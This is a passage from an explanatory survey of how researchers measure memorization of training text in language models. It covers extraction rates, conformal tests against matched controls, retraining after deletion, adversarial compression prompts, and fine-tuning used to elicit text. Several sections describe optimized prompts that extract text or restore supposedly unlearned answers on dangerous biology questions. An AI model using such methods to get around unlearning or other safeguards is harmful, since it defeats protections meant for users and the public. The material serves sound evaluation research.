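A claim such as "the model has memorized 1 percent of its training data" depends first on how one counts. Two later papers converted the 600 GPT-2 examples into a share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues got 0.00000015 percent, and Nasr and colleagues got about 0.00001 percent, more than 60 times as much. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that even 1 percent is a lot of text because training datasets are so large. For The Pile, it would be about 8 gigabytes, counting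 repeated passages each time they occur.

One model can produce training text more often than another yet have memorized less of it. Among the open models that Nasr and colleagues tested, the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia produced training text about twice as often as the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo. In the first billion tokens, it also produced more distinct sequences of training text, about 811,000 against 591,000. As output grew, however, Pythia increasingly repeated earlier sequences and GPT-Neo overtook it, reaching more than 30 million distinct sequences after 500 times as much output. A short test would therefore have wrongly suggested that Pythia had memorized more.

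Models memorize some books more than others partly because of repetition. Popular books and famous lines appear in many places online, so a model may be trained on them far more often than it would be from its developer's copy of the book alone. In the study of 200 books, the seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, and both contain widely quoted lines. But repetition on the web can't explain why models of similar size differ on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent in DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices, but they can't say which ones, because companies disclose little about how they train their models.

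Larger models memorize more on average, but a smaller model can memorize more of a particular book. At the 50 percent threshold, Pythia 12B's coverage of *Sandman Slim* was about twice that of Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures were tiny. The type of model also matters. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Given the same prefixes, these models revealed much less personal information from their training data than ordinary language models did. Using more steps, with fewer blanks filled in at each, generally made an exact copy more likely.

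Nearly all of these figures, like the one for *The Da Vinci Code*, are lower bounds on what a model has memorized. An upper bound is much harder to find. Nasr and colleagues describe discoverable extraction as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover, because it gives the model the true prefix, but it missed the 618 passages that came out only without their true prefixes.

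## When does reproducing a text show that the model memorized it?

A model can produce training text word for word without having memorized it. If a training document lists the numbers from 1 to 100, the model will probably complete the list after "1, 2, 3, 4", but it would do so even without training on that document. To show memorization, researchers need evidence that the model gives a text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. Retraining the model without the text would test this directly, but is too expensive for large models. Researchers can instead use a matched comparison, which runs the same procedure on training text and on similar text that could not have been in the training data.

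Researchers have long run such comparisons as informal checks. Cooper and colleagues, in their study of near-verbatim extraction, also tested text from outside the training data, where a sound procedure should find no memorized text. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, also by Cooper and colleagues, turns this check into a statistical test with a known error rate.

### How the test works

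To test whether a model memorized a passage, a researcher compares it with control passages that are similar in source, format and length but that the model has not seen, usually because they were written after its training cutoff. The researcher scores every passage the same way, for example by the probability that the model generates the second half when given the first. A high score for the tested passage is evidence of memorization only if few controls score as high.

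With N controls, the test computes a conformal p-value for the candidate s:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself, so p is the share of all N + 1 passages that score at least as high as the candidate. Before looking at any scores, the researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized. The candidate passes if p is at most α.

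Suppose there are 99 controls and α is 5 percent. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5/100, or 0.05, and the candidate passes. With five, p is 0.06 and it fails. The candidate therefore has to score higher than the fifth-highest control, whose score is the threshold. In general, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. At an α of 1 percent, the candidate has to beat all 99 controls. At 0.5 percent, K is zero and no candidate can pass, because p can't fall below 0.01. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 controls.

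The guarantee follows from a symmetry. If the candidate is an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The test calls it memorized only if it ranks in the top five, so the test is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. Ties can only lower this rate, since they count against the candidate. The 5 percent limit holds for any distribution of scores.

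Statisticians call this symmetry exchangeability. It means that if the model had not seen the candidate, the way the candidate was chosen would not make it more likely than any control to score high or low. A poor match between the candidate and the controls breaks the symmetry. If the candidate is a legal form and the controls are poems, the form will score higher because forms are easier to predict, and the true false-positive rate will exceed α. If some controls are contaminated because they quote older text that was in the training data, they raise the threshold, and the test misses passages that the model has memorized.

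The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1 percent, the true false positive rate is between about 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of such sets. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1 percent should expect about five false positives, and would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false positive among them down to 0.1 percent.

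### Short and long endings from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model saw the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued by greedy decoding:

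| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the model reproduced the controls, adjusted slightly upward because the sample is finite. For 10-token endings, the floor is 1.84 percent, about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54 percent. Testing only training passages would have made the whole 7.54 percent look like memorization. The comparison cannot show which of the reproduced passages the model had memorized and which it could have predicted anyway. With even shorter endings, the two groups are hard to distinguish. The model predicted a single next token correctly for 65 percent of the training passages and 58 percent of the controls.

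The floor for 50-token endings comes from the only control passage whose ending the model reproduced, and that passage turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. An exact match of this length is therefore strong evidence of memorization, at least for ordinary encyclopedia prose.

Generation probabilities allow a finer comparison than greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold probability for counting an ending as memorized was 0.95 for 10-token endings and 0.0000089, or about one in 112,000, for 50-token endings. After Cooper and colleagues subtracted the false-positive rate, 2.64 percent of the long endings and 1.06 percent of the short ones counted as memorized, whereas the raw rate was higher for the short endings. The 50-token threshold also suggests that the minimum probability of 0.1 percent in the study of 200 books was cautious, since that minimum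 is more than a hundred times as high.

A close check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls were contaminated with text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the share of 50-token endings that counted as memorized from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting, where a candidate has to beat every control.

Controls also help test whether larger models memorize more. A larger model predicts all text better, so it might reproduce more training text for that reason alone. Cooper and colleagues compared the versions of OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, setting each model's threshold from its own scores on the controls. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the shares of passages counted as memorized were 7.62, 9.08 and 11.38 percent, so better general prediction does not explain the whole increase. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the share was about 3.7 percent for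 both of the larger models.

### Four pairs of books

The question about a book is how much of that particular book the model has memorized, so there is no population of passages to sample from. The overlapping windows of a single book also share most of their text, which breaks the symmetry behind the p-value. For books, Cooper and colleagues therefore used a simpler comparison without a guaranteed false-positive rate. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, published after the data ended in December 2023. They then scored every 50-token stretch of both books, each after the 50 tokens before it. The threshold is the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

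| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

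These thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A value of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38 percent per token, roughly what the model gives the most predictable stretch of *The Secret of Secrets*. If it gives a stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* an average of 50 percent per token, that stretch has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, nearly a million times the threshold.

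New books quote old ones, and one famous quotation could push the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and lines from *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues traced the highest-scoring passages with help from the AI model Claude, which searched the web, then checked each passage by hand and removed those that came from earlier sources.

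The model trained on *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, but only one stretch of the book scored above the threshold, and its scores are practically indistinguishable from those of the other Finder book. A book can therefore test negative even if it was in the training data and is older than the control.

The books in each pair share an author and genre, and in two pairs they also share a series, but they cannot be matched for fame. People have written a great deal about *The Da Vinci Code*, so a model may have learned the plot from summaries, which could help it predict the novel's sentences without having stored their wording. Knowing the plot can make a surprising name predictable, and that alone can raise the probability of a passage a thousandfold. Scores just above the threshold are therefore weak evidence of memorized wording, though scores many orders of magnitude higher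 are harder to explain by knowledge of the plot.

Some texts have no closely matched controls. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle can't write any more Sherlock Holmes stories, so the controls for his stories would have to be other mysteries or English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as researchers describe the controls and limit their claims accordingly.

### Memorized text that would never appear

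A stretch of text at the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* has a probability of 10⁻²¹, so a model would have to be sampled about 3 × 10²¹ times for a 95 percent chance of producing it once. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Researchers can detect such text with the matched comparison only because access to the weights lets them compute its probability without generating it.

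Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. The text must pass the matched comparison, and a stated procedure must also produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of tries. As an illustration, they use 100,000 tries and a 95 percent chance of success, which requires a probability of at least 0.003 percent per try. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this standard word for word, or 18.7 percent if up to five tokens may differ. More than four fifths of the memorized text fails the word-for-word standard, though some of it comes close and might appear with luck. For example, a passage with a one-in-a-million probability per try has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 tries.

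The limit also depends on the decoding method. Beam search, which takes about as much computation as 20 random samples for each stretch of text, recovered 10.4 percent of the novel word for word. That includes 1.8 percent of the novel that 100,000 samples would not reliably produce. Even so, a model may have memorized most of a novel and still be unlikely to reproduce most of it.

The test limits false positives but not false negatives. All 5,000 Wikipedia candidates came from the training data, and fewer than 3 percent of the 50-token endings passed at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but the model may also have memorized some that failed. Researchers in this field generally prefer to miss memorized text rather than report memorization where there is none.

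### Completing text that researchers removed from the training data

Two papers from 2025 argue that reproducing a text does not prove that a model memorized it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the direct test that is too expensive for large models. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it completed the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted these passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch and tested it on the same passages.

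When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages. They then repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which also deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages:

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training tokens removed | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
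| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact deletion, the surviving passages included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many other pages quote with small differences in wording or punctuation. After the strictest filter, they were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet with dashes between the letters or the ten times table. They also included a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, which a model can put together from facts and a format without having stored that particular list.

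Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no case of a model composing a long, distinctive passage by itself. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. The passages this model memorized were also often boilerplate, especially software licenses.

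In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained existing models on damaged copies of new texts, including a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. Some copies had random tokens in place of part of the text, and others had letters randomly switched between upper and lower case. The copies shared no long run of tokens with the original, so a search of the training data for long matches would have missed them. The models still learned to reproduce the original exactly or almost exactly. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights did so when random tokens had replaced about half of the text.

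### Memorization measured in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue more generally that reproducing a text does not by itself show that a model memorized it. A model that can do arithmetic may correctly answer "What is 2 to the power of 100?" with a 31-digit number. If the question and answer appear in its training data, the answer matches a training text exactly, but the match is not evidence that the model memorized that text.

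They propose measuring how much better a model predicts a passage than a reference model does. The reference model represents what one can learn about language in general, and in their text experiments it is a model that trained on much more data. With P_model and P_ref as the probabilities that the two models give the passage, the memorized information is approximately

memorized bits = log₂(P_model / P_ref), or zero if P_ref is higher

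If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the tested model has memorized about 40 bits of it. The answer to the question about 2 to the power of 100 adds almost nothing to this measure if both models can do the arithmetic. The controls of Cooper and colleagues serve the same purpose, but they compare many passages in one model instead of two models on one passage.

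Morris and colleagues used the measure to estimate how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits per string. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so any success in predicting them comes from memory. As the researchers added strings, the stored information rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. The number of bits per weight depends on the setup, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels.

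At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training data of a recent model of that size at 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, so such a model cannot have memorized most of its training text. But a 100,000-word novel takes about 0.6 megabytes even without compression, so the model could still hold thousands of novels. This limit is consistent with the study of 200 books, which found near-complete memorization of a few popular books but not high memorization on average.

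Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text with duplicates removed, and compared how often the models completed training passages and 10,000 passages from outside the training set. With very little training data, the models completed every training passage from a 32-token prompt. As the amount of data grew, this rate fell and then leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for the outside passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that when a training set is large enough and has no duplicates, generalization explains all successful completions.

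### How far the reply about near-duplicates reaches

Cooper and colleagues reply that both papers count near-duplicates of training text as unseen text. They define a passage as part of the training data if a sufficiently close copy of it is, so completing the Sixth Amendment after one exact version was removed from the data is still a sign of memorization. This is a good answer to the 40 percent figure, and Liu and colleagues largely make the same point. They mainly criticize defining training data by exact or overlapping runs of tokens, and they report that, in most cases, text that a model can complete was in its training data.

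The reply does not account for the 1 percent of passages that remained after the strictest filter. A model can continue the alphabet or a multiplication table without having seen a near copy. Controls handle these cases better than a broader definition of training data does, because the model would complete unseen lists of the same kind equally often, which would raise the threshold for counting a passage as memorized.

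The reply is weaker against Morris and colleagues. Their additional filtering ensured that no 64-token passage occurred twice, but passages that differed by a word or two could have remained. If some outside passages were near copies of training passages, some of the completions that Morris and colleagues attribute to generalization were memorization. This doesn't affect their random-string experiment, since long random strings have no near-duplicates. Their comparison between training and outside passages is also effectively a matched comparison, and Cooper and colleagues would likewise make no claim of memorization when the two rates are equal. Cooper and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 reproduces 50-token endings far more often from training passages than from controls doesn't contradict Morris and colleagues' result, because OLMo 2's training data contain repeated text.

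Text that is part template is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues tested one passage from a genealogy website that asks the same questions about thousands of surnames. Given the opening with the name McSweeney, the retrained model completed the page's questions about the family's origin, crest and coat of arms. If the controls were ordinary prose, this passage would score far above them and count as memorized. If they were unseen pages about other surnames from the same website, the model would probably complete those too, and the passage would not count as memorized. Both results would be correct, because the model has memorized the template but can fill in the name from the prompt. Its output is therefore no evidence that it memorized the page about the McSweeneys.

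## Can a prompt supply the answer that it appears to draw out?

In the McSweeney example, the model produced everything except the surname, which was in the prompt. A prompt can also contain the whole answer, as when Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages word for word. The model reproduced 70.1 percent of the passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of the others. The 2020 extraction study of GPT-2 disallowed such prompts. But a prompt found through search or training can contain the answer in a form that no reader would recognize.

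### Prompts shorter than their targets

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a way to allow any prompt without counting mere repetition as memorization. They were dissatisfied with the usual completion test because a developer can pass it by instructing a model not to finish certain texts, which leaves the weights as they were. Their test lets the investigator use any prompt, however strange, as long as it is shorter than the text it brings out. For a model M and a target text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

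ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

Here x* is the shortest prompt after which M produces exactly y under greedy decoding, and the bars denote length in tokens. If the ratio is above 1, the text counts as memorized. The reasoning is that a prompt with fewer tokens than its target cannot contain the whole target, so the model's weights must hold the rest.

Since nobody can try every prompt, a program searches for a short one. It starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the network's gradients to estimate which swaps will make the target more probable. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer; otherwise it adds five tokens. The search may miss the shortest prompt, in which case the true ratio is higher than measured.

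Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the method on Pythia models. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they found prompts shorter than the quotation for 47 percent of a set of famous quotations. They found no such prompts for strings of random tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, which the model could not have seen.

The result for random strings was inevitable, because there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, fewer than one random string in ten thousand can have a shorter prompt. The news sentences are a real test, because English is predictable and a model might need only a few hints to produce a sentence it hasn't seen. In a third check, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotations, and 11 percent of the paraphrases still had shorter prompts. They took the drop from 47 percent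 as evidence that the method detects exact wording. But the paraphrases were newly written, so some of the 11 percent may be false positives.

### A quotation from 2026

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The search found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" (a ratio of 1.21). It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark about imagining the worst possible scenario, which the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals (a ratio of 1.05). By the rule, Llama 2 had memorized both, even though Brunson made his remark after the model was trained.

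Cooper and colleagues had to relax the definition of success, which weakens the counterexample. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published code marked a prompt as successful, but the model failed to produce the target when it generated text from that prompt. They therefore required only that the target's tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. At that minimum, sampling would produce the whole Brunson remark about 9 percent of the time, and greedy decoding might not produce it at all.

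The Brunson prompt also includes much of its target. Among fragments of several languages, it contains "allowed", "worst", "THEN go do" and "possible scenario". A penalty for reused words might push the prompt's ratio below 1. The Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target, but the original paper's featured example has the same problem as the Brunson prompt. Its four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" includes "TOBE".

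Neither weakness justifies the threshold of 1. The definition allows a prompt to reuse the target's words, and the search will use them if they help. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already considered stricter thresholds, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and found that far fewer texts then counted as memorized.

### How much a prompt can carry

The argument from length goes wrong because it treats all tokens as equal. The search can choose each token of the prompt freely from the whole vocabulary, while most tokens of an English sentence are fairly predictable from the ones before. Information theory puts both on one scale. Choosing one of V equally likely tokens takes log₂ V bits, so a prompt of n free tokens can carry at most

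n × log₂ V bits

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or about 15 bits per token, so the 22 tokens of the Brunson prompt can carry about 329 bits. A target token needs 4 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1/16. If that is typical of the Brunson remark, all 23 of its tokens need 92 bits, and the prompt can carry more than three times that. The Gretzky prompt can carry about 210 bits, and its target would need 68 at the same rate. By this measure, neither prompt is evidence of memorization, even though Llama 2 may well have memorized a line as famous as Gretzky's.

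In other results from the same method, the prompt is too short to supply the whole answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for a famous quotation and added two optimized tokens, "Iron imper". The model answered with a 16-word saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Two tokens can carry 30 bits, and one of these gives away the start of the first word. At 4 bits per token, the 16 words need at least 64 bits. The request for a famous quotation also narrows the choice, but it is the same for every target, so the search could not have hidden information about this saying in it.

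Feng and Schwarzschild later counted bits in this way with other colleagues in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which examined tests of unlearning, or training meant to remove information from a model. In one such test, researchers had optimized a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to nearly 55 percent. The usual interpretation was that the information had never left the model. Feng and colleagues calculated that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers, at two bits per four-option question, take up about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle have contained them all.

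But a prompt can only contain information that was available to the search that produced it. The search for this prompt used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to more than a thousand others. In the Brunson case, by contrast, the search worked toward the target itself. A bit count gives the most that a prompt could have supplied, but judging what it did supply also requires knowing what information was available to the search.

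Feng and colleagues tried to show that such a transfer happens. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the biology questions until it had memorized the answers. They then optimized a prompt on the copy, using seven of the questions, and put it before the questions they gave the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They infer that the prompt injected knowledge, but it may instead have made a small model better at answering with a letter. In a separate experiment, an unlearned model with an optimized prompt scored 53.9 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 percent when they judged the text the model wrote. Optimizing a prompt on a copy trained with a false answer key would help distinguish the two explanations.

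### Trained prompts for facts

Researchers who study what facts models store had met the same problem several years earlier. The LAMA benchmark, from 2019, expresses each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. A person writes one sentence for each relation, and the model fills in the blank in "Dante was born in ___". The early experiments used BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The LAMA paper treats the score as a lower bound on what BERT had stored, since a better-worded sentence might bring out more.

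Others then looked for better prompts, using additional facts from the database Wikidata that did not overlap with the test. LPAQA collected and paraphrased sentences and kept those that worked best on those facts. AutoPrompt searched for any sequence of tokens that worked, readable or not. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with OptiPrompt. A network turns each input token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. OptiPrompt adjusts those numbers directly, so the prompt need not correspond to any text.

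Accuracy rose with each method, from 31.1 percent for the hand-written prompts to 34.1 for LPAQA, 42.2 for AutoPrompt and 48.6 for OptiPrompt. If all of these were lower bounds, BERT would have stored at least 48.6 percent of the facts. This reading assumes that facts about some people are no guide to facts about others, as Dante's birthplace is no guide to John Donne's.

Zhong and colleagues showed that the assumption is false. In the test, the correct answer was Antarctica for 72 percent of the places whose continent BERT had to name, and French for 60 percent of the people whose native language it had to name. Always giving the most common answer in the additional facts scored 17.3 percent overall. A simple statistical model that also used the words in each name scored 24.6 percent. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

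To find out whether prompts exploit such patterns, the researchers trained prompts on a version of BERT with random weights, which had not been trained on any text and so had no facts to recall. OptiPrompt still got 19.9 percent of the answers right, compared with 50.8 percent with the real BERT on the same slightly reduced test. AutoPrompt got none right on the random network, but this does not rule out that it exploits such patterns too. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. When the string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" followed a person's name, BERT gave the person's position as "bishop" for every person in the test.

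Even a small change of wording can push a model toward one answer. The hand-written prompt for the same relation was "has the position of", and LPAQA's version added "a" at the end. That raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although only 27.3 percent of the people were bishops.

Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that some model could predict from the additional data alone from those that none could:

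| Prompts | Predictable facts (10,546) | Other facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompts disappears on the less predictable facts. OptiPrompt keeps an advantage of almost nine percentage points there, so it probably brings out some facts that BERT had stored and the hand-written prompts missed. The split between more and less predictable facts is imperfect, since a better statistical model might find patterns in the less predictable ones too. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether optimized prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

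### Prompts that favor certain answers

Hand-written prompts can also favor particular answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a test that uses the same relations as LAMA but makes every answer to a relation equally common. With hand-written prompts, BERT's accuracy was 30.4 percent on LAMA and 16.5 percent on the new test. BERT kept giving the same popular answers. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52 percent of its predictions on average, while the five most common correct answers covered under 8 percent of the cases. Some of the drop may have another cause, because evenly spread answers probably include more obscure places, which BERT is less likely to have learned about.

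When Cao and colleagues blanked out the subject as well, leaving only "___ was born in ___", BERT's predictions for the second blank still resembled its predictions with the names in place. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. This explains why, in the prompt searches, "was born in" scored 40 percent on where a person worked, while "used to work in" scored 11 percent. The first prompt is about birthplace, but the cities BERT tends to predict for it happen to match the answers in the test.

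Cao and colleagues also examined two common ways of helping a model. One is to put solved examples before the question. Ten examples raised accuracy from 30.4 to 36.2 percent, mostly by showing BERT what kind of thing to name, such as a city. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer moved up the ranking about as often as it moved down, so the examples didn't generally help BERT choose between them.

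The other is to add a passage about the subject to the prompt. BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.1 percent where the passage contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.4 to 23.3 percent, where it did not. Blanking out the answer in the passage removed only part of the benefit, because BERT could often work out the missing word from the rest. A prompt can therefore still supply the answer after the answer has been deleted from it.

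These experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards, and Cao and colleagues tested only models that fill in blanks. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about current chat models. But a prompt could supply the answer to any type of model, and this could happen more easily with larger ones.

### More than a thousand tokens in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a trained prompt can hold. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained a separate vector for each text, placed in front of it, until the model predicted the text's tokens correctly. With a single vector, Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted at least 99 percent of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens, when it predicted each token from the vector and the true text before it. Sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens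 in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

The maximum length of text that one vector could hold was the same for old books that were probably in the training data and for fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024. A vector could even hold 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Describing the output from such a vector as text recovered from the model's memory would be wrong for the fan fiction and unsupported for the books.

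The limit depends on how hard the text is to predict. Kuratov and colleagues added up the bits that a model needs for a text without the vector. If the total was below a threshold, which differs between models, the model could reproduce the text perfectly from the vector. Random words need more bits per token than prose, so fewer of them fit. A passage that the model had memorized would need very few bits and so would take up little of the vector's capacity. The equal results for books and fan fiction suggest that the models had not memorized enough of these books to affect the results.

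The size of the vector sets an upper limit. With d numbers of b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens, a vector can hold at most

L = d × b / log₂ V

arbitrary tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, this is 32,768 bits or about 1,931 tokens. In practice, the vector reduced the number of bits needed for a book passage by only about 2,100, or 6 percent of its theoretical capacity. But that is more than enough for a famous quotation or a list of answers. The same concern applies to OptiPrompt, although its training never included the test answers and so could pass on only general patterns.

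### Precautions and what they miss

The simplest precaution is to fix the prompt before seeing the target. The prompt can be a standard question or be chosen by a rule such as "use the 50 tokens that come before the passage". Either way, the researcher can't put the answer into the prompt by searching for wording that produces it. Researchers may still tune a prompt on other examples, as in LPAQA and OptiPrompt, but they then have to check whether the prompt has picked up patterns that those examples share with the target.

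A fixed prompt can miss much of what a model has stored. LAMA's hand-written prompt for citizenship follows the ungrammatical pattern "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen", with "Norway" as the expected answer. BERT got none of the 966 facts right with this prompt. With OptiPrompt, it got 47 percent right, and 39 percent even among the less predictable facts. Someone who relied on the fixed prompt would have concluded that BERT had stored nothing about citizenship.

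Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar gap for text. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of training to forget, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but optimized prompts shorter than the answers still made it produce a considerable share of them. Running the same search on a copy of Phi-1.5 that was never trained on the invented authors would show how much of this result came from the prompts.

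The second precaution is to run the whole procedure, including any search, on targets that the model cannot have learned. The conformal test does this with a chosen error rate. It works for any kind of prompt, because whatever a prompt supplies will also raise the scores of the unseen texts. But with the Brunson remark as the only control, the p-value for Gretzky's line could not fall below one half, and each additional control needs its own search, which can take hours. For facts, a network with random weights can serve as the control.

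This precaution excludes knowledge that could be mistaken for a guess. BERT may have learned that the Dutch designer Jan van Krimpen spoke Dutch, but a statistical model could infer it from his name, so the answer doesn't count as evidence. In LAMA, 31 percent of the facts fall into this group. Similarly, producing a memorized text doesn't count as evidence of memorization if an optimized prompt works equally well for unseen texts.

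The third precaution is to count the bits that the prompt can carry and compare them with the bits needed to encode the target using a model that had not seen it. Only the difference has to come from the weights. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set a limit on the prompt's bits in advance, as an "injection budget". Only free choices count toward it. The 50 tokens before a passage in a book add nothing, because the book determines them, although they may contain clues to what follows. Trying 1,000 prompts and reporting the best one adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), even if a person wrote them all.

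Counting bits requires no unseen targets, but it assumes that every prompt uses its full capacity, and the vectors of Kuratov and colleagues used only a small part of theirs. The Gretzky prompt may likewise have supplied far fewer than 210 bits, with most of the text coming from the model's memory. Counting bits cannot show whether this happened. The problem is worst for short texts, because a dozen freely chosen tokens can carry more information than is needed to specify a typical sentence.

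## Does fine-tuning bring out stored text or teach the model to write it?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Because this changes the model's weights, it can supply much more information than a prompt. If a model recites a novel after being fine-tuned on it, that is no evidence that the model had stored the novel beforehand. Researchers who use fine-tuning for elicitation therefore have to train on examples that don't contain what they are looking for. They can then check whether the model produces text or facts that the examples could not have taught it.

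### Training on Murakami, testing on other authors

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried this with copyrighted books. (They are not the team that deleted passages from training data and retrained its models.) They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original text. Each training prompt gave the summary, a target length and the name of the author to imitate. They tested the models on summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

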